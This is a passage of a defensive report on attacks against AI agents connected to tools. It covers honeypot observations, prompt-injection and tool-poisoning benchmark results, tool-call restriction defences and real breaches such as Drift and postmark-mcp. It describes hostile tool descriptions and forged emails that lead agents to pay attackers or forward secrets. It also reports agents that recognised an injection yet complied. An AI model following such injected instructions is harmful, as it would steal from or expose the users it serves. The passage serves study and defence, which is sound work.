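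Wiz also reports prompt injection against several agent products, including Node-RED. The attackers apparently tried to make an agent run a command that would contact their server, so they would know the injection had worked. Wiz did not capture these prompts. It inferred them from the programs that ran on the decoys afterwards, so the evidence for prompt injection is weaker than the evidence for the LiteLLM attacks. The successful sessions ended with mining software on the machine.

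Wiz describes these patterns but doesn't give a total number of attempts, so readers can't tell whether a given attack happened twice or thousands of times. Decoys also attract mainly mass attacks. Criminals who have chosen a particular company for its customer data have no reason to visit an anonymous server, and the decoys that record the most activity are often those that don't require a login. A decoy can show that attackers know a technique and what they look for first, but not how likely it is that the shop, with its tool server on an internal network, will be attacked this year.

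Newer malware appears to search for the same things as the visitors to these decoys. Callahan's *NadMesh Botnet Marks the Shift From AI Compute Theft to Credential Harvesting* describes a network of hijacked machines that the Chinese research group QiAnXin XLab discovered in July 2026. The network searches for exposed AI services to steal cloud keys, and MCP servers top its list of targets.

### From disclosure to first attack

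The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, and gives federal agencies a deadline for fixing each one. The catalogue includes flaws in the workflow platforms n8n and Langflow. The table compares three flaws whose dates are known.

| Flaw | Became public | First recorded attack | CISA listing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | 7 April 2025 | By 5 May 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
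| n8n, CVE-2025-68613 | December 2025 | 26 December 2025 | 11 March 2026 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33497 | 20 March 2026 | 19 August 2026 | Not listed by 27 August 2026 |

Attack code for the n8n flaw, an escape from the expression sandbox, was available on GitHub by 22 December. *About the Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* notes that the security company Resecurity reported signs of exploitation four days later. Akamai, which runs a global network of decoys, saw a botnet called Zerobot using the flaw in January 2026 and described this as the first reported exploitation. The two accounts conflict, but in both, attackers were using the flaw within weeks.

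CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 11 March 2026, according to *CVE-2025-68613*, the record in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. SC Media's *CISA adds n8n RCE flaw to list of known exploited vulnerabilities* reports that federal agencies then had two weeks to patch. A company that waited for the listing before upgrading would have started 75 days after Resecurity's report.

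It is a little surprising that Zerobot targeted this flaw, because exploiting it requires an n8n account. The botnet's operators may have had stolen or guessed passwords, or they may have sent the request to every server they found, hoping that a few would accept it. Exploiting CVE-2026-21858 requires no account, but neither Censys nor Cybersecurity Dive knew of confirmed attacks using it when they wrote about it after its disclosure.

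Langflow's CVE-2025-3248, which can also be exploited without an account, entered the catalogue 28 days after publication, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025). Attackers were still using the flaw 19 months later. Posts collected on the same page in November 2026 describe an intruder who exploited it on a decoy run by the security firm VulnCheck and tried to get keys for AI providers.

The third flaw in the table, CVE-2026-33497, exposes the key that Langflow uses to sign its login tokens, which lets an attacker log in as an administrator. The advisory of 20 March included a working example, but little happened until someone added the flaw to a popular scanning tool on 13 July, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026). CrowdSec, which gathers attack reports from its users' machines, started looking for matching requests on 3 August and saw the first on 19 August.

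That first request came 152 days after the advisory, but such requests may have started earlier, since CrowdSec had no detection rule before August. By the end of the month it had seen 275 addresses sending them. Most of the activity came within a few days, and 157 of the 251 addresses it examined in detail were in one Amazon cloud region in Dublin. One operator could easily have rented most of them. CrowdSec says it recorded attempts and cannot confirm that any succeeded. If one did, the server's owner would have to replace the signing key as well as upgrade Langflow.

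CrowdSec also found six other Langflow flaws in the CISA catalogue as of 27 August 2026, the latest added on 4 August. In June, according to Wiz, CISA had added the LiteLLM flaw in the function for testing MCP settings. A listing is good evidence that attackers use a flaw, but the absence of one is weak evidence that they don't, since CVE-2026-33497 was missing while CrowdSec was recording attempts to exploit it. Attacks on these platforms continued between September and November, including those on Langflow and Node-RED that Arghire reported.

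### Intrusions into real servers

Attackers behaved on real servers much as they did on the decoys. Microsoft (2026) describes what intruders did on three systems in actual use: a LiteLLM gateway, a Kestra workflow platform, and an installation of RAGFlow, which lets models answer questions from a company's documents. In all three, the intruders went after secrets. Microsoft sells security products and selected these cases, so they do not show how common such intrusions are.

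At the LiteLLM gateway, the intruders probably entered through the same MCP test function that Wiz saw under attack. They copied the secrets in the program's environment, including the connection details for its database. They used these to log in to the database, which was on Microsoft's cloud rather than the gateway, and copied its records of models and access keys. The company would have had to replace those keys as well as the ones on the gateway. The intruders also installed mining software and set up a way to get back in.

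The intruders probably bypassed Kestra's login and created a workflow that ran commands for them. Kestra had access to the software that managed other programs on the same machine, so the intruders could also read those programs' settings, where companies often keep passwords and cloud keys. If the shop ran its tool server on the same machine as a platform with this kind of access, an intruder on the platform could copy the payment key, not just use it through the refund function. The intruder could also reach everything else the tool server can.

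In RAGFlow, the intruders altered the program to send them a copy of every model provider key entered from then on, instead of installing mining software. RAGFlow continued to work normally, and the change could survive a restart. An administrator who suspected a theft had to remove the altered code before entering new keys, or the intruders would have received those too.

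## Controlled tests of agents connected to tools

Server logs and decoys show what intruders do to software, but they rarely show what made an agent misuse a connector. Wiz, for example, had to infer the prompts that attackers used on its decoys. In a controlled test, researchers write the hostile text or build the hostile tool themselves, so they know what the agent read and can count how often it obeyed.

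### How the tests work

A test needs services filled with made-up data, a harmless task, an attack, and a way to check the outcome. AgentDojo, which many researchers use, simulates services such as a bank and a staff chat. An agent might have to pay a bill, and one of its tools returns text containing an instruction to send money to someone else. A program then inspects the simulated bank to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether the attacker received anything.

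The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the forbidden action happened. The task completion rate is the share of runs in which the agent did what the user wanted. Researchers usually measure completion both with and without attacks, because a defence can prevent attacks by stopping the agent from working.

Suppose the shop runs its support agent on 50 tickets that contain hostile instructions (the numbers are again invented). The agent issues a refund to the attacker in 20 runs and resolves the customer's complaint in 40. The attack success rate is 20/50, or 40%, and the completion rate under attack is 40/50, or 80%. At least 10 runs must belong to both groups, since 20 + 40 is 10 more than 50. In those runs the customer and the attacker both get money, so neither has a reason to complain.

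In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the descriptions of an agent's tools. Their May 2026 results cover eight models, all now old. GPT-4o carried out the hidden instruction in 99.7% of runs and completed the user's task in 99.8%. Qwen3 32B had the lowest attack success rate, at 72.3%.

### Office work on a simulated platform

The workflow part of the *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, from May 2026, simulates office services including Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Slack, Zoom, Snowflake and PayPal. It has 335 harmless tasks, 107 tests in which an outsider attacks an agent working for an honest user, and 78 tests in which the user is malicious. The attacks cover nine kinds of harm: financial fraud, data theft, messaging abuse, deletion of sensitive files, abuse by bots, misinformation, unsafe content, copyright infringement and promotion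 of illegal activity.

The platform judges an attack by its effect on the simulated services. In one fraudulent-payment test, the attack counts as successful only if its intended recipient receives the exact amount in a completed transfer. In one of the workflow tests, the user told the agent to deal with pending emails, and a forged email led it to forward a login verification code to an outsider.

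| Agent software | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 65.9% | 89.4% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 63.1% | 76.4% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 50.8% | 79.8% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.0% | 96.4% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 42.4% | 88.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.8% | 69.8% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 26.1% | 61.0% |
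| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.3% | 91.5% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.1% | 82.7% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 7.2% | 56.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest attack success rate, but mainly because it often fails to complete tasks. It completed the user's own task in only 43 of the 107 attacked runs, and an agent that fails partway through a task often fails to carry out the attack too. Claude Opus 4.6 is a better example of resistance, since it also completed most of the harmless tasks. *MCP-SafetyBench* (December 2025) had found that no model it tested combined strong task performance with a robust defence. In the DTap tests, task performance and defence were mostly unrelated.

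The software around the model also seems to matter. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2 63.1% of the time in OpenAI's kit and 26.1% in OpenClaw. The model also completed fewer harmless tasks in OpenClaw, so some of the difference may again reflect failure to carry out tasks rather than caution. Another explanation, from the researchers, is that OpenAI's kit tends to send several tool calls at once. They often saw agents built with it refuse only after carrying out a harmful action.

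These rates depend heavily on how the researchers made the attacks. They refined each one in up to ten rounds against GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's kit and kept those that worked. The rates for other models therefore measure how well attacks designed for GPT-5.1 work on them. Someone who refined attacks against Claude Opus 4.6 would probably succeed more than 11.1% of the time. In the platform's tests on customer records, the success rate rose from about 37% in the first round to over 85% within three rounds.

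The attacks depended on disguise, since none of the agents in the workflow tests carried out the malicious goals when the researchers stated them openly as user requests. Attacks involving money succeeded somewhat less often, on average in 34% of tests involving PayPal, compared with 47% for Gmail and 56% for Google Calendar. But GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's kit committed the fraud in 90% of the financial fraud tests. Each kind of harm had only about a dozen tests, so a single result can change such a figure by about eight percentage points.

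### When the tool server is hostile

In most of these tests, the tools are legitimate and the malicious text comes from an email or a document. Shaikh and Montaruli (November 2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, instead connected each agent to two MCP servers, a legitimate one with five working tools and a malicious one. The malicious server could put instructions in a tool's description, input descriptions or results. The study combined 18 models, 12 agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 combinations. The tools really ran, and a separate server recorded any stolen data it received.

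The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the tests, but the successes varied widely in severity. In 64.9% of them, the only evidence was that the agent had made the call the attacker wanted. In another 23.0%, something also contacted the attacker's server, and in the remaining 12.1%, a secret verifiably arrived there. Confirmed theft therefore happened in about 2.8% of all tests (0.229 × 0.121). Making the attacker's call is still a failure, but the 2.8% figure is more relevant to a company worried about stolen secrets.

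The attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% of the time against Amazon Nova Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 8 of 530 tests and explicitly refused in 223, citing the hostile description. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the attack as a prompt injection but made the harmful call anyway, so a sensible explanation in an agent's log does not prove that the agent acted safely.

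Nine of the 12 frameworks had attack success rates between 23% and 26%, and the researchers found no deliberate defence against hostile tool descriptions in the code of any of them. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it rejects two tools with the same name. AG2's rate was 4.6% because of limits on what it can execute.

This appears to contradict the large gap between OpenAI's kit and OpenClaw in the DTap results. The results probably differ because Shaikh and Montaruli mostly tested libraries that pass a server's text straight to the model, while OpenClaw is a finished agent with its own instructions and way of running tools. A company that builds on a bare library will probably get little protection beyond the model's own.

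The researchers also tried a simple scanner that searches tool descriptions for suspicious patterns. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly rejected 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. They sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected them all. Anomaly had given a similar answer about OpenCode, placing malicious tool servers outside its threat model.

In *COPEX* (October 2026), Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues found much higher rates. They kept the agent software the same and changed only the model. Attacks through a hostile server or tool succeeded in 44.2% of tests with Claude Opus 4.7, 61.8% with GPT-5.5 and 73.9% with Grok 4.3. The average for nine models was 62.5%.

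One reason is that the model has no chance to resist some of these attacks. In one, the server reports success while it secretly gives an outsider remote access to the machine. This is an example of the first of the five routes to harm, and even a more careful model would make the same call because it looks harmless. The results also depend on how the attacks are scored. For 15 of the 25 kinds of attack, another model judged whether the attack had worked. When the researchers scored six kinds of attack both by fixed rules and with a model, they got different success rates. Readers can reasonably compare models within one benchmark, but usually not percentages from two different benchmarks.

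Birhan and colleagues also tested a defence in which a second model scans the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results. On eight kinds of attack, the defence reduced the average success rate by 48.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3. It scans each description only once, when the tool is registered, so it would miss later changes like those PromptArmor recorded in connectors. It scans each result only after the call has run, when the server may already have done damage.

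### Limits on tool calls

Another approach is to restrict which calls the model can make, since an attacker may fool it. This restriction applies whether or not the model can see the secrets those calls use.

Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, ran agents on seL4, a small operating system kernel whose core security properties are mathematically proven. The kernel let the agent call only the functions each task needed. The tests, published in November 2026, used GPT-4o mini and the banking and staff chat parts of AgentDojo, with 249 attack cases run three times each. Attacks succeeded in 358 of the 747 runs (48%) without these limits and in 52 (7%) with them.

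Completion fell from 68% to 58% without an attack and from 46% to 43% with one. Alhindi reports no significant loss, since drops of this size could be due to chance. But the tests without an attack used only 37 tasks, too few to rule out a real loss of ten points.

If two of the shop's 2,000 tickets contain attacks and the limits have the effects that Alhindi measured, the limits would prevent about 0.8 successful attacks on average and leave about 200 more legitimate tickets unresolved. This could still be worthwhile if staff can handle those tickets and one attack could trigger hundreds of refunds, but the decision is much harder than it would look from the attack success rate alone.

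The limits were also as good as they could be, because Alhindi took the permitted functions from AgentDojo's own solution to each task. A company has to set its limits before it knows what the next customer will want, so it would probably permit more functions. But the limits don't depend on the model's judgement. When Alhindi replaced the model with a program that attempted everything the attacker wanted, the kernel still blocked 181 of 248 attacks (73%).

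Every attack that got past the limits used only functions that the user's task needed. In about half of them, the agent was allowed to pay a bill and sent the money to the attacker. The shop would have the same problem, because an agent that handles double charges needs the refund function. *Sapien* (2026), published in October, assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and examined which AgentDojo attacks its rules would still allow. In 82.1% of them, the harm was in the meaning of a permitted action, usually in something the agent wrote, such as a message.

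Stricter rules can also check the details of a call, such as who receives a payment. In Progent, a model writes such rules for each user request, and ordinary code enforces them. NOMOS instead turns a company's written policy into fixed rules in advance. Yu, Kim and Choi (*NOMOS*, October 2026) compared the two systems on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using Gemma 4 26B. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (November 2026) gives Progent's latest results with GPT-4o.

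| Defence | Model | Attack success, before and after | Completion without attack, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| seL4 limits | GPT-4o mini | 48% → 7% | 68% → 58% |
| Progent, its own evaluation | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent, tested by Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |

Yu and colleagues compared their own system, NOMOS, with Progent, but the completion rates come from only 16 tasks, so the ranking of the two systems is uncertain. In one task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The request didn't include the account number, so Progent had nothing to check the recipient against, and some payments went to the attacker. NOMOS allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. This stopped every payment to the attacker's account,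 but it also stopped the real payment, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

An agent often has to act on information it finds in a document, and a rule based on the user's words cannot distinguish a genuine account number from a planted one. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, NOMOS also let the attacker redirect money to someone the user had paid before. The attack success rate excludes those payments because the policy permitted them.

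The shop is in a better position because its payment records show which customer made each charge. But even if it limited refunds to the customer who wrote the ticket, that customer could still persuade the agent to refund a legitimate purchase.

A much simpler filter also does well. It has a model choose the relevant tools from the task description before the agent reads any outside text. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (November 2026) recalculated AgentDojo's published results for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. With the filter, 6.5% of attacks succeeded. When there was no attack, the agent completed 69.7% of tasks with the filter and 67.1% with no defence. With a prompt injection detector instead, 7.9% of attacks succeeded, but task completion fell to 42.1%.

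Sometimes a company can keep hostile text away from its agents. Alhindi built a team of five agents, also on GPT-4o mini, that processes suppliers' invoices. Only one of them could read email, and that agent could not make payments or change bank details. In 23 of 40 runs, the agents still passed a hostile note from an email to the agent in charge, and in seven that agent changed a supplier's bank account. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read email with an ordinary program that extracts four fields from each invoice. In 40 further runs, the note never reached an agent. The shop could extract order numbers this way, but a person or a model would still have to read the complaint.

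These tests of call limits used models that are either small or old. If an agent ran on a model as resistant as Claude Fable 5, there would be fewer attacks left to prevent, but the limits could still stop it from completing some legitimate tasks.

### Test services and real workflows

The main objection to all these tests is that the services and attacks are artificial. DTap criticises AgentDojo because its tools return fixed text with the attack added at the end. DTap's services are more realistic, but it uses only attacks that had already worked in a simulation. The 63% rate for GPT-5.2 may overstate how often hostile emails would succeed against a real company, which may filter its mail or have a person approve payments. Test results can also understate the risk, since a determined attacker can keep adjusting an attack to one company's agent, while most benchmarks try a fixed set of attacks.

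Researchers have also found the same weakness in workflows that people actually use. *Comment and Control*, from May 2026, examined 112,568 GitHub Actions workflows and 9,154 n8n templates. GitHub Actions is a service that runs automated steps when something happens in a software project. The paper confirmed that outsiders could hijack the agent in 4,174 of the GitHub workflows (3.7%) and eight of the n8n templates (0.09%). These percentages are out of all the workflows examined, including those without an agent, so the percentages among workflows with one must be higher.

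In the paper's GitHub examples, the agent could leak credentials. In the n8n examples, an outsider could tamper with database queries or run commands on the server. The vulnerable GitHub workflows relied on 15 shared components, including official ones for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor CLI, so fixing one component could protect many projects.

This is good evidence that the weakness exists outside simulated services. It does not validate the benchmarks' percentages, because it counts vulnerable workflows rather than successful attacks, and the researchers used test copies with made-up secrets. The low n8n figure is also useful context for Tang and colleagues' count of n8n templates without a human approval step. The two studies used different collections and criteria, but a missing approval step clearly doesn't mean that a stranger can take over the workflow.

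The researchers reported the flaws to the maintainers of the shared components and, in some cases, to the owners of the workflows. By the time the paper came out, their reports had led to seven acknowledgements and seven fixes or partial fixes. GitHub, Google, Anthropic and Snowflake paid them rewards.

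## Breach reports: stolen connector tokens and malicious components

Breach reports describe attacks on real companies, whereas those tests used made-up customers and money. The table compares seven cases from August 2025 to October 2026.

| Case | Compromised part | Authority used | Reported harm | Part played by an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drift, August 2025 | Chat product holding customers' tokens | Access that customers had given Drift | Theft of customer records and the keys in them | None |
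| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Tool server, malicious by design | The user's email service | Secret copies of outgoing email | Sent the emails |
| Gainsight, November 2025 | Apps connected to Salesforce | Access that customers had given the apps | Exposure of customer records, extent disputed | None known |
| Zapier, November 2025 | Packages for outside developers | Zapier's right to publish packages | Infected packages online for several hours | None |
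| Trigger.dev, November 2025 | An engineer's laptop | The engineer's GitHub account | Copied code and vandalised projects | None |
| Claude accounts, 2026 | Users' computers | Users' logged-in sessions | Stolen usage | The thieves used the model themselves |
| Binance, October 2026 | Engineers' computers and an internal AI tool | Engineers' credentials | Theft of $6.3 billion | Helped intruders reach two more computers |

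### The Drift thefts

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of these companies connect it to Salesforce, an online service for keeping customer records and support cases. In August 2025 intruders used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the campaign, dates the thefts to at least 8 to 18 August. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

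The intruders had been preparing for months. Salesloft hired Mandiant, an incident-response company owned by Google, and published Mandiant's findings in the Salesloft *Trust Center*. Between March and June, the intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account and used it to download code, add a guest user and set up workflows. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud account and took the tokens that linked Drift to its customers' other software. In its final summary, Mandiant adds that they stole secrets from environment variables. One of these secrets may have given them access to the cloud account, but Mandiant doesn't say so in the summary.

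The intruders sent requests with valid tokens, and Salesforce processed them as it would have processed requests from Drift. They didn't need to trick the chat agent or find a flaw in Salesforce.

Larsen and colleagues believe the thieves mainly wanted more credentials. After copying the data, the thieves searched it for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. A count of the resources a stolen token can reach doesn't include what these credentials open. If a customer had pasted a password into one of the shop's tickets, a thief with the helpdesk token could also reach whatever that password opened, and the shop could not list those systems in advance.

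Cloudflare (2025), which runs network services for websites and used Drift on its own, published a detailed timeline of what happened to it.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 August | Intruders log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with Drift's credential |
| 13–14 August | They study how the data is organised and how much they can request at once |
| 16 August | They count the support cases |
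| 17 August | They copy the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then delete the export job |
| 20 August | Salesloft disconnects Drift from Salesforce for all customers |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |

The thieves copied the data so quickly that an access token valid for one hour would have been enough. Parkinson and colleagues conceded that short leases have this weakness. Salesloft revoked access three days after the thieves had copied Cloudflare's data. A shorter token lifetime might have interfered with the five days of preparation, but only if the thieves had no refresh token.

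Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Cloudflare does not ask customers for secrets, but some paste keys or logs into support cases. The text could therefore also contain secrets for other companies' services, which Cloudflare could not replace. Sixteen days after the theft, it told customers to treat anything they had shared in a support case as compromised.

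The thieves could have been detected by their network addresses. Salesloft told partner companies that genuine Drift requests came only from a known list of addresses, and to treat any other successful connection as suspect. The thieves who targeted Cloudflare logged in from Amazon and DigitalOcean servers that were not on the list. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from listed addresses, the thieves could not have used them from those servers. They might still have been able to send requests from inside Drift's own cloud account, but Salesloft would have had a better chance of noticing.

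Salesloft at first underestimated the breach, announcing that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August Google confirmed that the intruders had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Elastic, a software company, received no notice that it was affected and found its Salesforce data safe, but it checked further and discovered one exposed email account.

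The kind of secret also affected how quickly companies could recover. Salesloft managed the OAuth connections centrally, so it could invalidate all the affected tokens by replacing Drift's client keys. Customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke each key themselves at the outside service. Salesloft kept advising them to do this until it took Drift offline on 5 September. Drift came back online on 16 September.

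### Gainsight, three months later

Gainsight sells software for tracking a company's dealings with its customers, and like Drift it connects to Salesforce. In November 2025 Salesforce noticed unusual activity in Gainsight's apps and warned that it "may have enabled unauthorized access to certain customers' Salesforce data", as TechRepublic's *Salesforce Confirms New Breach Linked to Gainsight Apps* (2025) reports. Salesforce revoked the apps' tokens and removed the apps from its marketplace. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Salesforce again found no flaw in its platform.

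Estimates of the damage varied widely. SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms' Salesforce instances* (2025) cites a Google researcher who knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce instances. The criminal group ShinyHunters claimed 285, according to Unit 42. Salesforce first listed three affected customers and later added more. Briefly's *Gainsight Expands Impacted Customer List Following Salesforce Security Alert* reports that Gainsight's chief executive said only a handful of customers had data affected.

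Several of these figures could be true at once, because an instance is potentially affected if the intruders could have used its token, even if they copied nothing from it. ShinyHunters had a reason to exaggerate, and Gainsight had a reason to give the lowest figure it could defend. The same caution applies to the figure of 700 in the Drift case.

In both cases the intruders abused access that customers had deliberately given to an outside product. After the Drift thefts, Cloudflare disconnected all outside products from its Salesforce account, gave each one new secrets and began replacing them weekly. The Gainsight case suggests that Cloudflare was right to look beyond Drift. But under this schedule a stolen secret could still work for up to a week, much longer than the three minutes or so the thieves had needed to steal the data.

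Microsoft (2026) places both breaches in a series of campaigns from mid-2025 to mid-2026, with methods commonly associated with ShinyHunters. Some of the intruders used phone calls to deceive people into granting OAuth access, so they did not need to compromise a supplier. This access works much like a stolen token, since the requests again arrive with permission that the customer has approved.

### A tool server that copied email

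A tool server called postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. Someone unconnected with the company published it on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. From version 1.0.16, the server added a hidden recipient to every message, so the publisher received a copy. Postmark said it had not published a tool server on npm before the incident.

The security company Koi found the change when its software flagged new behaviour in that version. Koi calls this the first malicious MCP server found in real use. According to Koi, the publisher had copied code from Postmark's genuine server on GitHub and added a single line. He did not answer Koi's questions, but deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed kept working and kept sending him email.

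In this case an agent did take part, using the server to send a message. The server added a recipient that the agent could not see, much like the hostile servers in Birhan and colleagues' tests. The evidence was in the email service's logs, which Postmark advised users to check.

Reviewing permissions would not have helped much either, because an email tool needs permission to send email. A limit on recipients, like those SandTrap can enforce, fits the problem better.

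ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that the publisher uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version on 17 September. These dates make it hard to believe Koi's account that the package earned developers' trust over 15 good versions and became part of their daily work. The 15 versions may have made the project look established, but nobody could have relied on it for long. A rule against installing very new packages would have been an easy defence.

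The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi guessed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which gave 300 organisations. It then assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. But downloads don't match organisations one for one, and automated systems also download packages. Koi calls the estimate a guess, but it also sells protection against malicious packages. Google's open-source security team also recorded the malicious line on 26 September in OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database, so the line's existence is not in doubt.

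### The Shai-Hulud worm at Zapier and Trigger.dev

In November 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 spread through npm. When a developer installed an infected package, a hidden script searched the computer for secrets and uploaded them. If the worm found an npm publishing token, it added itself to the victim's packages and released new versions. It compromised more than 500 packages and affected over 25,000 code repositories, according to Trigger.dev, a workflow platform that was one of the victims.

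Zapier used a library that depended on an infected one, and its routine automatic updates downloaded the worm. The worm then published altered versions of some of Zapier's packages for outside developers. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Zapier/Ai-Actions-React package* (2025) shows that one of these was for Zapier's AI actions. GitLab attributes the infection to an account takeover, but Zapier says it confirmed that the access did not come from a compromised account.

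Zapier noticed the changes at 5:50 UTC on 24 November and removed the packages at 10:30. It says they were available for 4 hours and 40 minutes, which is the time between those two events. The packages must have been online before Zapier noticed them, so they were available for at least slightly longer. Zapier told its developers at 15:58, about ten hours after it noticed the changes.

Zapier found no loss of customer data and no integrations built with the infected packages. Its response kept some workflows from finishing while services restarted, and took a test product down for more than two hours. The worm had reached the packages that other developers use to connect their software to Zapier, and it could have spread to them if Zapier had responded more slowly.

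The worm infected a Trigger.dev engineer's computer on the evening of 24 November, while the engineer was trying out a new project. About two hours later, an intruder used the engineer's credentials to begin copying code from the company's GitHub account. The intruder made 669 copies, partly overnight, and watched the engineer's activity the next morning. After nearly 17 hours, the intruder overwrote 199 branches (separate lines of work on the code) and closed 42 proposed changes.

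Trigger.dev's staff found out because their chat channel filled with notifications. About four minutes later they removed the engineer's account from GitHub, which stopped the attack, and they restored all the branches within seven hours. But nobody had noticed the intruder copying the code. If the intruder had then left quietly, the staff might have found out much later or not at all.

The intruder could also have reached customers through Trigger.dev's GitHub app, which could read and change code in their repositories. A day after the attack, the engineer found a private key for the app in the laptop's trash folder, where the worm could have read it. Trigger.dev replaced the key within 85 minutes of finding it, almost 48 hours after the infection.

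Trigger.dev points out that the intruder would also have needed each customer's installation number, which was stored in a database that remained secure, but concedes that someone with the key could have requested a list of installations from GitHub. The company found no evidence of such access but could not rule it out.

The worm could not infect Trigger.dev's packages because the engineer's laptop had no npm publishing token, and publishing required a second login factor anyway. GitHub also rejected four attempts to overwrite protected branches. Trigger.dev had left branch protection off for many repositories, and has since turned it on for all those with meaningful code.

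### Stolen Claude sessions

In 2026 criminals took over Claude accounts by using common malware to copy the browser data that keeps a user logged in. Someone who has this data can use the account without a password or a second login factor. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (2026) quotes a notice in which Anthropic told affected users that the thieves had consumed their usage.

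Anthropic's systems detected the activity, and the company signed out the affected sessions, removed saved payment cards and refunded charges it identified as unauthorised. Anthropic had no reason to think the malware came from Claude or from the victims' use of it.

The known harm resembles the LLMjacking that decoy operators recorded. A thief could do more harm with a stolen session if the user has connected Claude to other services. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* warns that a thief could reach business data or connected tools. It also mentions a ChatGPT flaw, found by the security company Check Point, that let attackers secretly run tasks in a victim's session and retrieve data from a connected Gmail account. Neither article reports that the Claude thieves used anyone's connectors.

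If the shop's billing manager had connected Claude to the payment company, a thief who stole her Claude session might be able to request refunds through the connector without ever seeing the OAuth token. The payment company could stop the refunds by revoking that token, but if the manager reconnected Claude before Anthropic ended the stolen session, the thief would regain access. For a similar reason, Malwarebytes advises users to remove malware before logging back in.

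### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 intruders stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report of 3 November.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded an infected developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the intruders had already learned about his work and colleagues. In September they posed as recruiters and approached another engineer, who was looking for a job. After several interviews, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

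On 20 October the intruders used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs wallet transactions. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, one of several cryptocurrencies they took.

Binance said in its first notice, *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked. The intruders apparently did not need to copy the keys because they could get the signing service to use them. If so, the service was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, as the shop's tool server would be if an intruder on the workflow platform asked it for refunds. A payment company may be able to reverse a refund, but by 3 November Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85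 billion of the stolen assets, less than half.

The AI tool's role is much less clear. The intruders may have used the engineer's normal access to give it instructions, or they may have tricked it. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that Binance's report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft on its own.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said this tool was the only real novelty. He said none of the other elements required a model, and listed them as an infected package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software.

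Segal's description fits the published sequence. Binance would have had a serious problem even without the AI tool, because one set of stolen credentials could run a script against the signing service. But the intruders went through the tool to reach the last two developers, and nobody outside the investigation can tell whether they could have done so as easily without it. To address the older weakness, Segal recommends running outside code only on a disposable virtual machine, which would have contained the malware in the coding test.

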